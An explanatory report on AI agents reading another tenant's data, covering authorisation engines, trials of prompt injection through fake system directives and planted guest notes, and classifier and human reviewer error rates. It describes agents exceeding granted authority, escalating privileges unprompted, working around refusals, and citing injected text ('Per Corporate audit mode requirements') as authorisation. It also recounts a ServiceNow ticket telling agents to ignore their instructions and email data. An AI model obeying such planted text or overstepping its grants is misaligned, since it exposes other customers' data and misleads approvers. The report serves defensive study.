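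Some information still leaked. Four answers reconstructed an exact protected value that had never entered the agent's context, and in another trial the number of rows left after filtering revealed information. For instance, an agent that may only count B's errors can still learn from the total that B had an outage.

### What written rules miss

The best argument for using a reasoning engine is that rules can't easily handle decisions that depend on meaning. A rule can allow an agent to read `export_errors`, but it can't easily determine whether reading that table will help with the current ticket. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that many security decisions depend on meaning, and that users can't list in advance every permission an agent will need.

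Models can help write the rules, but someone still has to decide what the rules should achieve. In *AutoCedar* (2026), a model proposes Cedar policies and a verifier checks them against a plan that a reviewer has approved. The resulting policy matched an independently prepared one in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote policies directly. Among completed runs, every mismatch came from the plan, and the verifier can't detect mistakes in a plan the reviewer has approved.

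In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model fills in a fixed set of fields for each tool call, such as whether the user's goal is clear and whether the tool serves it. Written rules then turn those values into a verdict. The model can't invent a rule or issue the verdict itself, but it can still choose a wrong value. In Beyond Zero's quick checks, AI similarly prepares attributes for a policy to use.

### Text that an attacker may have shaped

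Google's engine can read prompts and agents' plans, which may contain an attacker's words. If someone plants a line in A's logs saying that the export can't be repaired without B's `customers` table, the agent may add that table to its plan. An engine that compares the agent's actions with its plan will then find that they match. Cloudflare accepts inferred intent as a signal of risk but warns that an attacker can shape it through the same text. *AgentCap* (2026) rejects an agent's declared intent as evidence of good behaviour because the model supplies it.

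Valente and Zalewski have two protections against this, the static floor and the challenges. The floor helps if it includes a rule about tenants. A rule that requires a grant from B for every cross-tenant read would stop the agent whether or not the planted text misleads the engine. The challenges are weaker, because the engine issues them when it detects risk or ambiguity. If the planted text causes the engine to misclassify the read as routine, the engine allows it and no person sees the request.

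The paper mostly describes the engine as adding restrictions, but Valente and Zalewski also imagine it loosening them by waiving security-key touches in low-risk situations, and they describe an "access bubble" that grows and shrinks with the work. For access to another tenant, the safer design lets the engine require a challenge before an action that would otherwise be allowed, but never lets it approve an action without a grant.

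Another defence is to limit what the model reads when it infers intent. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) derives its record of intent only from the user's request in trusted conversation. *MetaPermit* does the same for two of its fields, while the others also depend on the arguments of the proposed call. Limiting the input in this way keeps a planted log line out of the record of intent, but it is less useful when the engineer's whole request is "deal with this ticket", because the details are then in text that a customer wrote.

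*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) objects more broadly that a model's authorisation decisions are opaque, vary from run to run and are hard to audit. It considers them unsuitable as the only control on safety-critical actions. Google doesn't propose using them alone, so the disagreement is mainly about how much the static floor should cover, which for tenant boundaries should be nearly everything.

### Inferred intent and the target tenant's consent

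Even if the engine correctly infers that the support engineer wants the agent to read B's error table in order to repair A's export, B still hasn't consented. Google can decide which of its employees' assignments justify opening its own documents, but a vendor can't make that decision for B's data.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish between choosing within a grant and expanding it. In their example, an agent is allowed to send a report to an approved partner contact. A trusted directory can establish that the contact is Alice, but an instruction in a document to copy Bob as well can't authorise the agent to do so. Similarly, if B has agreed to let the agent read errors from the export service, the vendor's own catalogue can show that they are in `export_errors`, but neither the catalogue nor A's ticket can extend the grant to B's `customers`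 table. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise recommends a new grant or stronger approval for sensitive actions, "rather than silently expanding reach".

Stronger proof of the engineer's intent doesn't solve this either. Vigfusson (2026) argues in *Google Beyond Zero makes intent the security boundary* for cryptographic evidence that an authorised person is behind each action, a product Vigfusson's company sells. Such evidence could show that the engineer started the task, but not that B agreed to it.

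Defenders of automated decisions can reply that B's contract may already cover the read. Zhou and Zhang accept that a workflow can authorise some adaptation in advance, within limits. If the contract allows reads of named error tables only during an open incident, software could check the table and incident number and allow the read at three in the morning without waking anyone.

This works better when the terms are more precise. If B agrees to access "when reasonably necessary", a reasoning engine has to decide what is necessary, and therefore what B agreed to. The vendor would then be using software it controls to interpret B's consent in its own favour. Terms that name specific tables and incident numbers leave much less to interpret.

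### Results from Google's own use

Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *Going Beyond Zero*, say that early prototypes and deployments inside Google show better detection of access abuse and protection of intellectual property. They also say the approach lets Google work quickly while meeting customers' regulatory requirements. They give no figures but promise further papers with implementation data. Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design company Canva, called the paper aspirational in a response to Valente and Zalewski and pointed out that Google hasn't built all the components.

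The paper gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the engine allows an action it should have stopped or challenges someone doing ordinary work. Even a low rate of challenges could take up many people's time. At 1,000 decisions a second, challenging one action in a thousand would produce 3,600 challenges an hour.

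## Whether model output may trigger elevation

Every request from an agent begins as text that a model wrote. The four views differ on what must happen outside the model before that text can give the agent access to another tenant.

### The stochastic deputy

Baig and colleagues call a program a stochastic deputy, their variant of Hardy's confused deputy, when three conditions hold:

1. It has authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it chooses which ones to use.
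2. Nothing guarantees that it chooses correctly, and the same input can lead to different choices.
3. It receives instructions and data through one channel, so anyone who can place text where it reads can compete with the person it works for.

An agent working on hotel A meets all three conditions if its manager's entitlement covers forty hotels and its tool takes a `hotel_id`. Instructing the agent to stay with hotel A does not guarantee that it will. Because its choices can vary, a hundred successful tests show only that failures are fairly rare.

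The server's entitlement check doesn't help either, because the manager is allowed to see hotel B no matter who chose it. To change the choice, an outsider only has to get a sentence into something the agent reads.

### Asking, causing and giving a reason

Model output can ask for an explicit elevation, cause an implicit one, or supply the reason that an approver reads before deciding. The four views allow different combinations:

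| View | Can the model ask? | Can its output cause elevation? | Does its reason count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing delegation | It has no need to | Yes, within the delegated tenants | No, because nobody reads one |
| No choice of tenant | Only for a new task | No | Only if someone is considering a new task |
| Approval by a person | Yes | No | Yes, as a claim labelled as the agent's |
| Automated decisions | Yes, with each call | It depends on the rule | Yes, if the software infers intent |

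Two of these entries need qualification. If the model picks from the list of permitted tenants, its output causes the elevation even without a tenant argument.

When approval is automated, the model's call causes the elevation if the rule checks only the user's entitlement. If the rule also requires a grant from tenant B, the call only requests elevation. If the software infers intent from an agent's plan, as Google's can, a reason the model wrote may affect the decision without any person seeing it.

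A good argument for letting agents request more authority is that the access they need can change from one task to the next. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that only needs to read a code repository for one task but has to write to it for the next, fixing a failing build. The paper proposes letting authority change, with more resistance to more consequential changes. The Model Context Protocol's step-up authorisation already lets clients request additional authority.

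Somebody still has to decide how much access to request. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), Google publishes the scopes that authorise each method of 517 programming interfaces. When a method has several scopes, any one is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. If a model drafts the request, the platform should use ordinary software to choose the scope, because the model may choose a broader one than the task needs.

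### A test of three tool designs

Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials to find out how much the design of a tool matters. In each trial, an agent had a hotel task and a tool server that held the only database credentials. The agent's user was entitled to three hotels but was working on one of them. The researchers compared three designs:

- The tool took a hotel number, and the server checked the number against the user's entitlement.
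- The tool took no hotel number, and the server used the hotel set for the session.
- The tool took a hotel number, but a standing instruction told the agent never to retrieve another hotel's data and to ignore any text that asked it to.

The trials also used four kinds of request. Three trials were controls with a harmless task. In 130 trials, the user asked for the same figures from a second hotel to prepare a comparison. Another 120 contained a fake system directive demanding the other hotel's data, and in the remaining 120 the demand was in a guest's note that the tool returned.

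The eight model configurations, from five providers, were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), and two small open models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Some agents reached the server through MCP and others through a command line or a local interface. The researchers tested whether the MCP and command-line versions enforced the same rules, and the two versions made the same decisions in all 27 cases.

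A trial counted as a leak if the server returned any row from a hotel other than the one the user was working on. Baig and colleagues identified leaks from the server's logs, after excluding some misattributed entries, not from the agents' own reports.

The table shows how many trials led to a cross-tenant read when the tool took a hotel number and the agent had no instruction against using it for other hotels.

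| Model | Comparison request | Fake system directive | Text in a guest's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The comparison request led to a cross-tenant read in 26 of 41 trials, or 63%. In the other 15, the agent didn't attempt one, so the server allowed every attempt. Several agents raised a concern about authorisation but provided the data anyway. One said that a successful tool call doesn't prove authorisation and asked the user to confirm, but included the other hotel's figures in the same answer.

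It is debatable whether these 26 reads were wrong. The user had asked for the comparison and was entitled to see both hotels, and many real managers would have welcomed the answer. Baig and colleagues count the reads as leaks because the user was working on only one hotel. They deliberately chose an ordinary business request because neither the server nor the model can determine from its wording whether the comparison is legitimate. The result is therefore better evidence about the entitlement check than about the models.

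The comparison request led to no cross-tenant reads in 33 trials with the written prohibition. In 56 trials with the hotel number removed, the server accepted no call that named another hotel, but agents bypassed the interface in 12 of them. They could do so because the test setup stored the scope where they could change it, unlike the full design, which uses a signed token.

### What a 10% bound permits

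The prohibition produced no leaks in 33 trials, but the 95% confidence interval that Baig and colleagues give for the leak rate has an upper bound of 10%. On a platform that handles 1,000 such requests a month, a 10% rate would mean 100 cross-tenant reads a month, or 1,200 a year.

The true leak rate may be much lower, but if it were 10%, 33 trials would still show no leaks about 3% of the time, because 0.9³³ ≈ 0.03. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, or one read a month, the researchers would need roughly 3,800 trials without a leak. They would also have to repeat the test whenever the model or the wording of the prohibition changed.

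More trials wouldn't change the answer for the tool without a hotel number, because its limit comes from its interface. A developer can check that limit by reading the interface.

### Differences between models

Susceptibility depended on the kind of attack as well as the model. GPT-5.4 mini followed every fake system directive but none of the guest notes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed all of the directives and half of the notes. Claude Opus 5 refused both attacks but followed every comparison request. A company that tested only one kind of request could easily misjudge its model's susceptibility.

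The three versions of GPT-5.6 refused everything, including the comparison. The trials can't show how much each difference between the models and setups contributed to this apparent big improvement over GPT-5.4 mini. Besides being from an earlier generation, GPT-5.4 mini was a smaller variant and used the command line, while the GPT-5.6 versions used MCP and saw aliases in place of hotel names.

Only Claude and GPT-5.6 received the written prohibition, so nobody knows whether it would have restrained Gemini, which obeyed every fake directive. Neither kind of injection caused a leak in 108 trials with the prohibition or with no hotel number, but those trials also used only Claude and GPT-5.6. Both models had refused the same injections without either protection, so the result is weaker evidence that the protections work.

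The small open models had four trials each, too few to estimate a rate. All the trials ran on one hotel platform, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the entitlement check would behave the same way on any platform.

### Agents that use more authority than they need

Other researchers have tested whether agents choose powerful tools when weaker ones would be enough. The following experiments show how agents behave when nothing outside the model limits their choice, though none involved separate tenants.

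Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 scenarios, each with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones. Any of the six could complete the task. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. The low-privilege tools sometimes returned a temporary error. The researchers counted a failure when an agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones.

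Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 failed in fewer than 10%. Errors made escalation more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent whose query for hotel A times out might similarly look for another way to get the answer.

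Scope expansion, one of the risk types that Yang and colleagues tested, resembles cross-tenant access because the tool affects several users or systems instead of one. Most models expanded scope less often than they bypassed safeguards. For Qwen3.5-397B, the rates were 13.1% for scope expansion and 45.7% for bypassing safeguards.

General safety training didn't reliably stop models from choosing excessive privileges. After one such method, the harmful-behaviour score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of choosing excessive privileges rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better, though Qwen3-8B still chose excessive privileges in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%.

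An easier remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran eight models on the same 544 scenarios, for 27,456 runs including variations. They added a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description, and some runs also included an instruction to use the least privilege necessary.

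For Qwen3.5-397B, the labels alone cut premature escalation from 38.4% to 19.1%. But most of the improvement was only a delay, because the agent tried each low-privilege tool once and then escalated anyway. With both the labels and the instruction, premature escalation fell to 2.9%, and the agent completed 51.1% of tasks without any high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%. It still used a high-privilege tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement but can't replace it.

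Agents also exceed limits in written instructions. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on skills, which are documents that describe how to do a kind of task and what is permitted. When choosing a skill, the models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of 600 requests, mostly by choosing one with more privilege than necessary. When choosing tools for a given skill, they failed on 45.2% to 66.6% of 1,543 requests. These failures include cases where a model chose nothing usable. The prompt for choosing a skill didn't mention least privilege, so that test measured the models' default behaviour, not their willingness to follow an explicit rule.

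*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to everyday delegation. The researchers expanded 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its user's instructions, such as deleting emails when the user had asked only for suggestions, into 286 tasks. They ran each task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses that deliberately didn't block unauthorised actions.

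Agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and more reasoning made almost no difference. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to unauthorised actions more often than malicious injections did (23.5% compared with 17.6%). This could be because developers train models to recognise injections but have done less about ordinary pressures. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), which tested agents on real MCP servers, found models especially vulnerable to injection, so which of the two causes more unauthorised actions may depend on the test.

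In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents that consulted the user before finishing a task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may not have caused the difference, since a more careful agent may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also answered every question consistently, which a busy hotel manager might not do.

Agents don't always ask for permission when they should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 48 scenarios, each in two forms. In one, the model judged a proposed action and could say that it needed permission. In the other, it had to carry out the task with tools and could stop to ask. Every model asked for permission less often when carrying out the task. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two forms differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but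 a vendor shouldn't assume that an agent will request access to another tenant just because its model says it should.

### A ticket that enlisted other agents

An agent can gain authority by getting another agent to act, without using a more powerful tool itself. ServiceNow makes software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work, and its agents can discover one another and divide up a task. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni tested how these agents would respond to a ticket that contained instructions for them.

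AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a ticket in which Costello told any AI agent reading it to ignore its instructions and email him sensitive data from someone else's ticket. The agent that read it called on other agents that could look up records and send email. Those agents worked with the permissions of whoever had triggered them, often an administrator. AppOmni says such attacks can succeed even with protection features switched on.

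ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed. It updated its documentation and warned customers, but left the feature on by default. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as saying much the same, that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" but is expected under certain default settings. ServiceNow's position is understandable, since it sells specialised agents that work together. Costello thinks that only human involvement would fix the problem, which would mean less automation, and that customers should at least have to switch the feature on themselves.

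The attack exposed data across users, not tenants, but the same mechanism could cross a tenant boundary if a support agent limited to tenant A can message an agent with standing access to tenant B. The support agent could then reach B's data without naming B in its own tool calls. To prevent this, the harness has to pass the original task's tenant limit along with the message and apply it to the second agent's calls.

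Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a control of this kind in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. They define privilege escalation as any action, including a message between agents, beyond the minimum that the user's task requires. Their system tracks how information moves through agents and tools and applies fixed rules to each path. It stopped every attack in their tests. But the researchers assume that agents escalate only when an attacker prompts them, which the experiments on ordinary tasks contradict. A vendor using such a system would also need rules for agents that overreach on their own.

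### Refusal and authorisation

Well-trained models do better than some of these averages suggest. When the tool would have let an attack succeed, Claude Opus 5 and the three versions of GPT-5.6 refused all 56 blatant injections. Some of the Claude agents also quoted the planted note back to the user and recommended finding out how it got into the record, which an entitlement check can't do.

Models also follow clear rules well. When Pochampally gave three models written policies that determined the right decision, their accuracy was between 97.3% and 100%, and all six errors were cases of asking an unnecessary question. Together with the 33 trials under the written prohibition, these results make a reasonable case that a vendor could choose a good model, give it an explicit rule about tenants and expect few violations.

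A good result on one test may not carry over to another. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that refused every injection on the hotel platform, but in Zhang and colleagues' matched tasks it took an unauthorised action in 11.7% of runs with an injection and 18.4% of runs with ordinary pressure. The server can usually enforce a tenant rule in every case if the rule is clear enough for a model to follow almost every time.

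Authorisation depends on whether someone with the right to decide has allowed the particular access. A model's refusal rate, even a perfect one, can't determine who may authorise access, because it measures only how often the model declines a certain kind of request. If a model refuses 999 of 1,000 injected requests for tenant B's error table, a server that checks only the vendor's entitlement will still serve the remaining one, even though B hasn't agreed to it.

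If B's administrator has approved the read and the model still refuses, the model's score on a safety test improves, but A's export stays broken. In the hotel experiment, GPT-5.6's refusals of the comparison request count as successes, but a manager who needed the comparison would see them as failures.

Noyan points out that no agent can misuse a credential that the platform never issued, however capable its model becomes. The platform can therefore let model output trigger a request for access to tenant B without trusting the model to decide whether to grant it. It must still treat the stated reason with caution. In the hotel trials, some agents that obeyed the injected text cited it as their authorisation, and one labelled the other hotel's figures "(Per Corporate audit mode requirements)". That agent could have put the same phrase in a request to an approver.

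## Whether reviewers catch wrong requests

Here, a request is wrong if the approver would refuse it knowing all the facts, for example because the agent picked the wrong tenant or because planted text prompted the request. If an agent justifies a request with "Per Corporate audit mode requirements" and no such requirement exists, the approver has to find that out, or the approval step only adds a delay. Most of the published evidence on how often reviewers notice wrong requests comes from desktop software and coding agents, so it should be applied to cross-tenant requests with some care.

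### People who see many prompts

Windows Vista's User Account Control feature asked people to confirm changes to the system. Fathi, a Microsoft vice president, reported in *User Account Control* that people with administrator accounts on their own computers approved 89% of these prompts, and 91% after the first service pack. Fathi worried that people were answering out of habit. In a lab study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt. With redesigned prompts that showed where a file came from, 83% could explain them, although people who can explain a prompt may still answer it wrongly.

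Microsoft also looked at whether fewer prompts made people less safe. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* describes two groups who tried an early build of Windows 7. One group was prompted for every system change, and the other only when a program made the change. People found more than two prompts in a session irritating, and the first group was nearly four times as likely to have such sessions. Malware turned up about equally often in both groups, so the extra prompts gave no measurable protection.

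Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Users accept 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

These approval rates don't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests if only 5 in every 1,000 were wrong. To find out whether reviewers notice wrong requests, someone has to submit some deliberately.

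In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid professional testers each did a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if approved, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they had less to lose than developers at work because the projects weren't their own. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated replacement for human approval. Even so, developers would have to catch several times as many dangerous commands for these prompts to be a dependable control.

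*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports much better results from people outside the software industry. In one part of the study, 34 participants each approved or refused 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. The prompts described each action in plain language, which probably helped. But more than a third of the actions were wrong, so participants also had good reason to stay alert. Wrong elevation requests should be much rarer, so Anthropic's experiment is the closer match in this respect.

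Many people avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. It attributes 105 of them partly to user review, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. An administrator who tires of elevation requests can similarly avoid them by giving the agent a permanent role, which replaces temporary elevation with standing access.

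An agent may also work around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and the agent carried on by another route. So if B's administrator refuses access to an error table, the harness has to block other routes to the same data.

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and interrupting when necessary. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. This approach suits programming better than tenant access. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but an agent may already have read another tenant's rows by the time someone interrupts it.

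### Automated reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action. The classifier's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. In the later comparison with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic says the miss rate on those fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Each test used different material, so these figures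 don't form a trend.

In most of the misses behind the 17%, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of a shared code branch. The same error could occur between tenants if a reviewer treated B's approval of a read last Tuesday as approval of one today.

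In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that left the target, the scope or the risk unclear. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs have similar names. Across 128 such requests, the agent attempted 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe ones. More than a third of the changes were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier.

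The classifier also did badly on the other 160 actions. It blocked 27 of 91 unsafe actions and 22 of 69 safe ones, so a block was almost no evidence that an action was unsafe. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed right and wrong targets close together, and they warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. But an agent still has to tell similar targets apart when it chooses between two customers with similar names or between two of B's tables.

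Models can do much better when a written policy determines the answer. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, gave three models 1,215 access requests with the policy and the relevant facts. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. A smaller version, Qwen3.5-9B, approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests. The correct answers came from policy engines such as Cedar's, so a platform with rules this clear doesn't need a model to apply them.

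Other automated reviewers try to predict what a user would decide. The model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) was 94.4% accurate on its high-confidence predictions and 66.9% accurate with no history of the user's choices. Accuracy here means agreement with users, and the paper also found that users still grant too much access. A predictor trained on an administrator who approves everything will learn to approve everything too. Cursor, another coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but this figure doesn't show how often the classifier is right.

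None of these percentages can be applied directly to tenant elevation. A coding prompt goes to a person who wants the task finished and may see a hundred more that day, while B's administrator works for another company and may see one request a month, which should reduce habituation. However, the command in Anthropic's experiment was visibly dangerous, whereas a wrong request for B's `export_errors` table can look exactly like a right one, which makes it harder to catch. In tenant elevation, too, people probably pay less attention as requests repeat, and models probably have trouble deciding whether earlier consent covers a new action.

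### What a reviewer can know

When the support agent asks for B's error table, the platform can fill in most of the request from its own records. It can't show whether B's job was related to A's failure, because the agent needs the table to find out. On that point, the administrator has only the reason the agent gives, which a model wrote, possibly after reading text planted by an attacker. Anyone who can influence the agent may therefore be able to make its approval requests misleading.

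Anthropic gives its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, withholding the agent's explanations and tool output, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic found that adding the withheld text made the classifier worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorised. However, without the tool output, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a query result from one it made up.

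A human approver needs some explanation, but the approval screen can put the agent's reason below the facts from the system. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most approval prompts in production consist of a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. "Read export_errors" also sounds harmless to an administrator who doesn't know that the table includes customers' email addresses.

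The screen can also draw people's attention to what they need to check. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues showed participants the same dialog repeatedly, then put critical information in a field that had previously held nothing useful. Some versions held back the riskier button until the participant had, for instance, typed out the field or moved the mouse across it. People who saw these versions were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw the ordinary dialog. An approval screen could ask the administrator to type the target tenant's name. This would help when the agent has confused Northgate Hotels with Northgate Hostels, but it wouldn't reveal whether the agent needs the data. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected typing to be annoying and thought it might suit decisions where a mistake is particularly serious.

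People sometimes do what a model suggests without checking it. In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. According to NDTV, the agent posted its answer without the colleague's permission. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an employee acted on the advice, which gave engineers access for over two hours to large amounts of data they weren't authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that "no user data was mishandled".

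The agent didn't need access to that data, because a person made the change. A prompt before the agent posted might have kept the bad advice off the forum, but a check on the agent's data access wouldn't have helped. An approver who treats the agent's recommendation as expert advice can make the same mistake when reviewing an elevation request. The record would then show that a person made the decision, even though they relied on the agent's recommendation.

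### A month with 1,000 requests

Suppose a vendor's agents make 1,000 elevation requests a month, and 5 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer spends three minutes on each request and refuses 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the valid ones. These rates are fairly generous assumptions.

The reviewer stops 4 of the 5 wrong requests and refuses about 20 of the 995 valid ones. Reviewing takes 50 hours a month, or 12.5 hours for every wrong request stopped. Only about one refusal in six is correct, so most engineers who complain about a refusal will be right, and the reviewer will feel pressure to approve more.

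The same work would take just over two hours at the pace of Yan's participants, who averaged about eight seconds per decision. But reviewers with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers would miss 4.3 of the 5 wrong requests each month, or about 52 a year.

The next table applies published error rates for automated reviewers to the same month. It is only an illustration, since none of the rates were measured on tenant elevation requests. The last row uses the rates for a detector from *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026), which flags web requests for records the caller is not allowed to access.

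| Reviewer | Wrong requests stopped (of 5) | Valid requests refused (of 995) | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful person (assumed) | 4.0 | 20 | 17% |
| Auto mode, Anthropic's first tests | 4.2 | 4 | 51% |
| Auto mode, unclear requests it checked | 1.5 | 317 | 0.5% |
| Web authorisation detector | 5.0 | 335 | 1.5% |

The detector caught every unauthorised request in its benchmark, but its false-alarm rate was 33.65%. If five in every 1,000 requests were wrong, it would raise about 340 alarms, and someone would have to go through them all to find the five. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide here, because a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time, more often than the careful reviewer, who is right 97.9% of the time.

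### Templates, second approvers, target tenants and samples

**Fewer, larger decisions.** Cloudflare thinks people should rarely be asked for approval, and then mainly for task templates rather than individual requests. It calls a prompt that people always accept "a ritual that trains people to ignore the one prompt that matters", and cites Windows User Account Control as an example. If templates covered 900 of the 1,000 requests, the reviewer could spend half an hour on each of the other 100 in the same 50 hours, though writing the templates would also take time. There is some evidence that people take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject a plan for being inefficient rather than dangerous.

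An obvious objection to making approvals rare is that it depends on good templates. If a template lets the agent read B's whole error table when it needs only an hour's worth of rows, and the agent uses the template thirty times a month, no person sees those thirty excessive reads. People also may not write good rules in advance. In another part of Yan's study, 35 participants set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They then approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for participants who had to decide on everything. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because each person's rules determined which actions that person saw. A template that names two tables and a recipient would also be much more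 specific than a rule about "spending money".

Cloudflare would correct templates by comparing them with what agents did. If many successful runs never used a permission, the software would propose removing it, and the policy's owner would decide. The owner would still have to understand the work, since an unused permission may be needed for a rare recovery.

If every request needed approval from two careful reviewers whose mistakes were independent, they would miss 4% of the wrong requests instead of 20%, or about one every five months. They would also refuse about 39 valid requests a month instead of 20, and the workload would nearly double. Their mistakes won't be independent, however, if both read the same screen and the same false reason.

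In Anthropic's experiment, a weak second reviewer would have added little. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second reviewer can also do harm. When Jing and colleagues put a model called Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B, it removed the one wrong approval but vetoed 171 lawful requests. A second approver is most useful when that person knows something the first doesn't.

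**The target tenant.** B's administrator has different information, including what B has agreed to and how sensitive the table is. Google's design has the same advantage because it can send a challenge to a document's owner. Sending requests to the target tenants also spreads the work. If the 1,000 requests are divided equally among 200 tenants, each administrator gets five a month, which leaves time to read them. However, B's administrator can't see A's ticket, so they may not know whether the task needs B's data. An engineer at the vendor who knows the case should check that first.

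The vendor can also investigate some approved requests after the work is over, when it is easier to see whether the agent needed the data. Investigating a random tenth of the requests would take 25 hours a month at 15 minutes each. But if five requests in a thousand are wrong, the sample would include at least one of them only about 41% of the time, and the agent would already have read the data. Sampling can therefore help improve templates and reviewers, but it can't replace approval. The vendor could find more mistakes by concentrating on requests that involve personal data or cover an unusual number of rows.

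Missed wrong requests are harder to count, because nobody knows which of the approved requests were wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which concerns agents that work across organisations, recommends planting known-bad requests among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends a limit on approvals per hour. If the vendor planted 20 bad requests a month, it would have 120 results after six months, enough to estimate an 80% catch rate to within about seven percentage points. The harness would have to ensure that approving a planted request never opened any data, and the vendor would need its customers' agreement before testing their administrators this way.

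## What an audit record can prove

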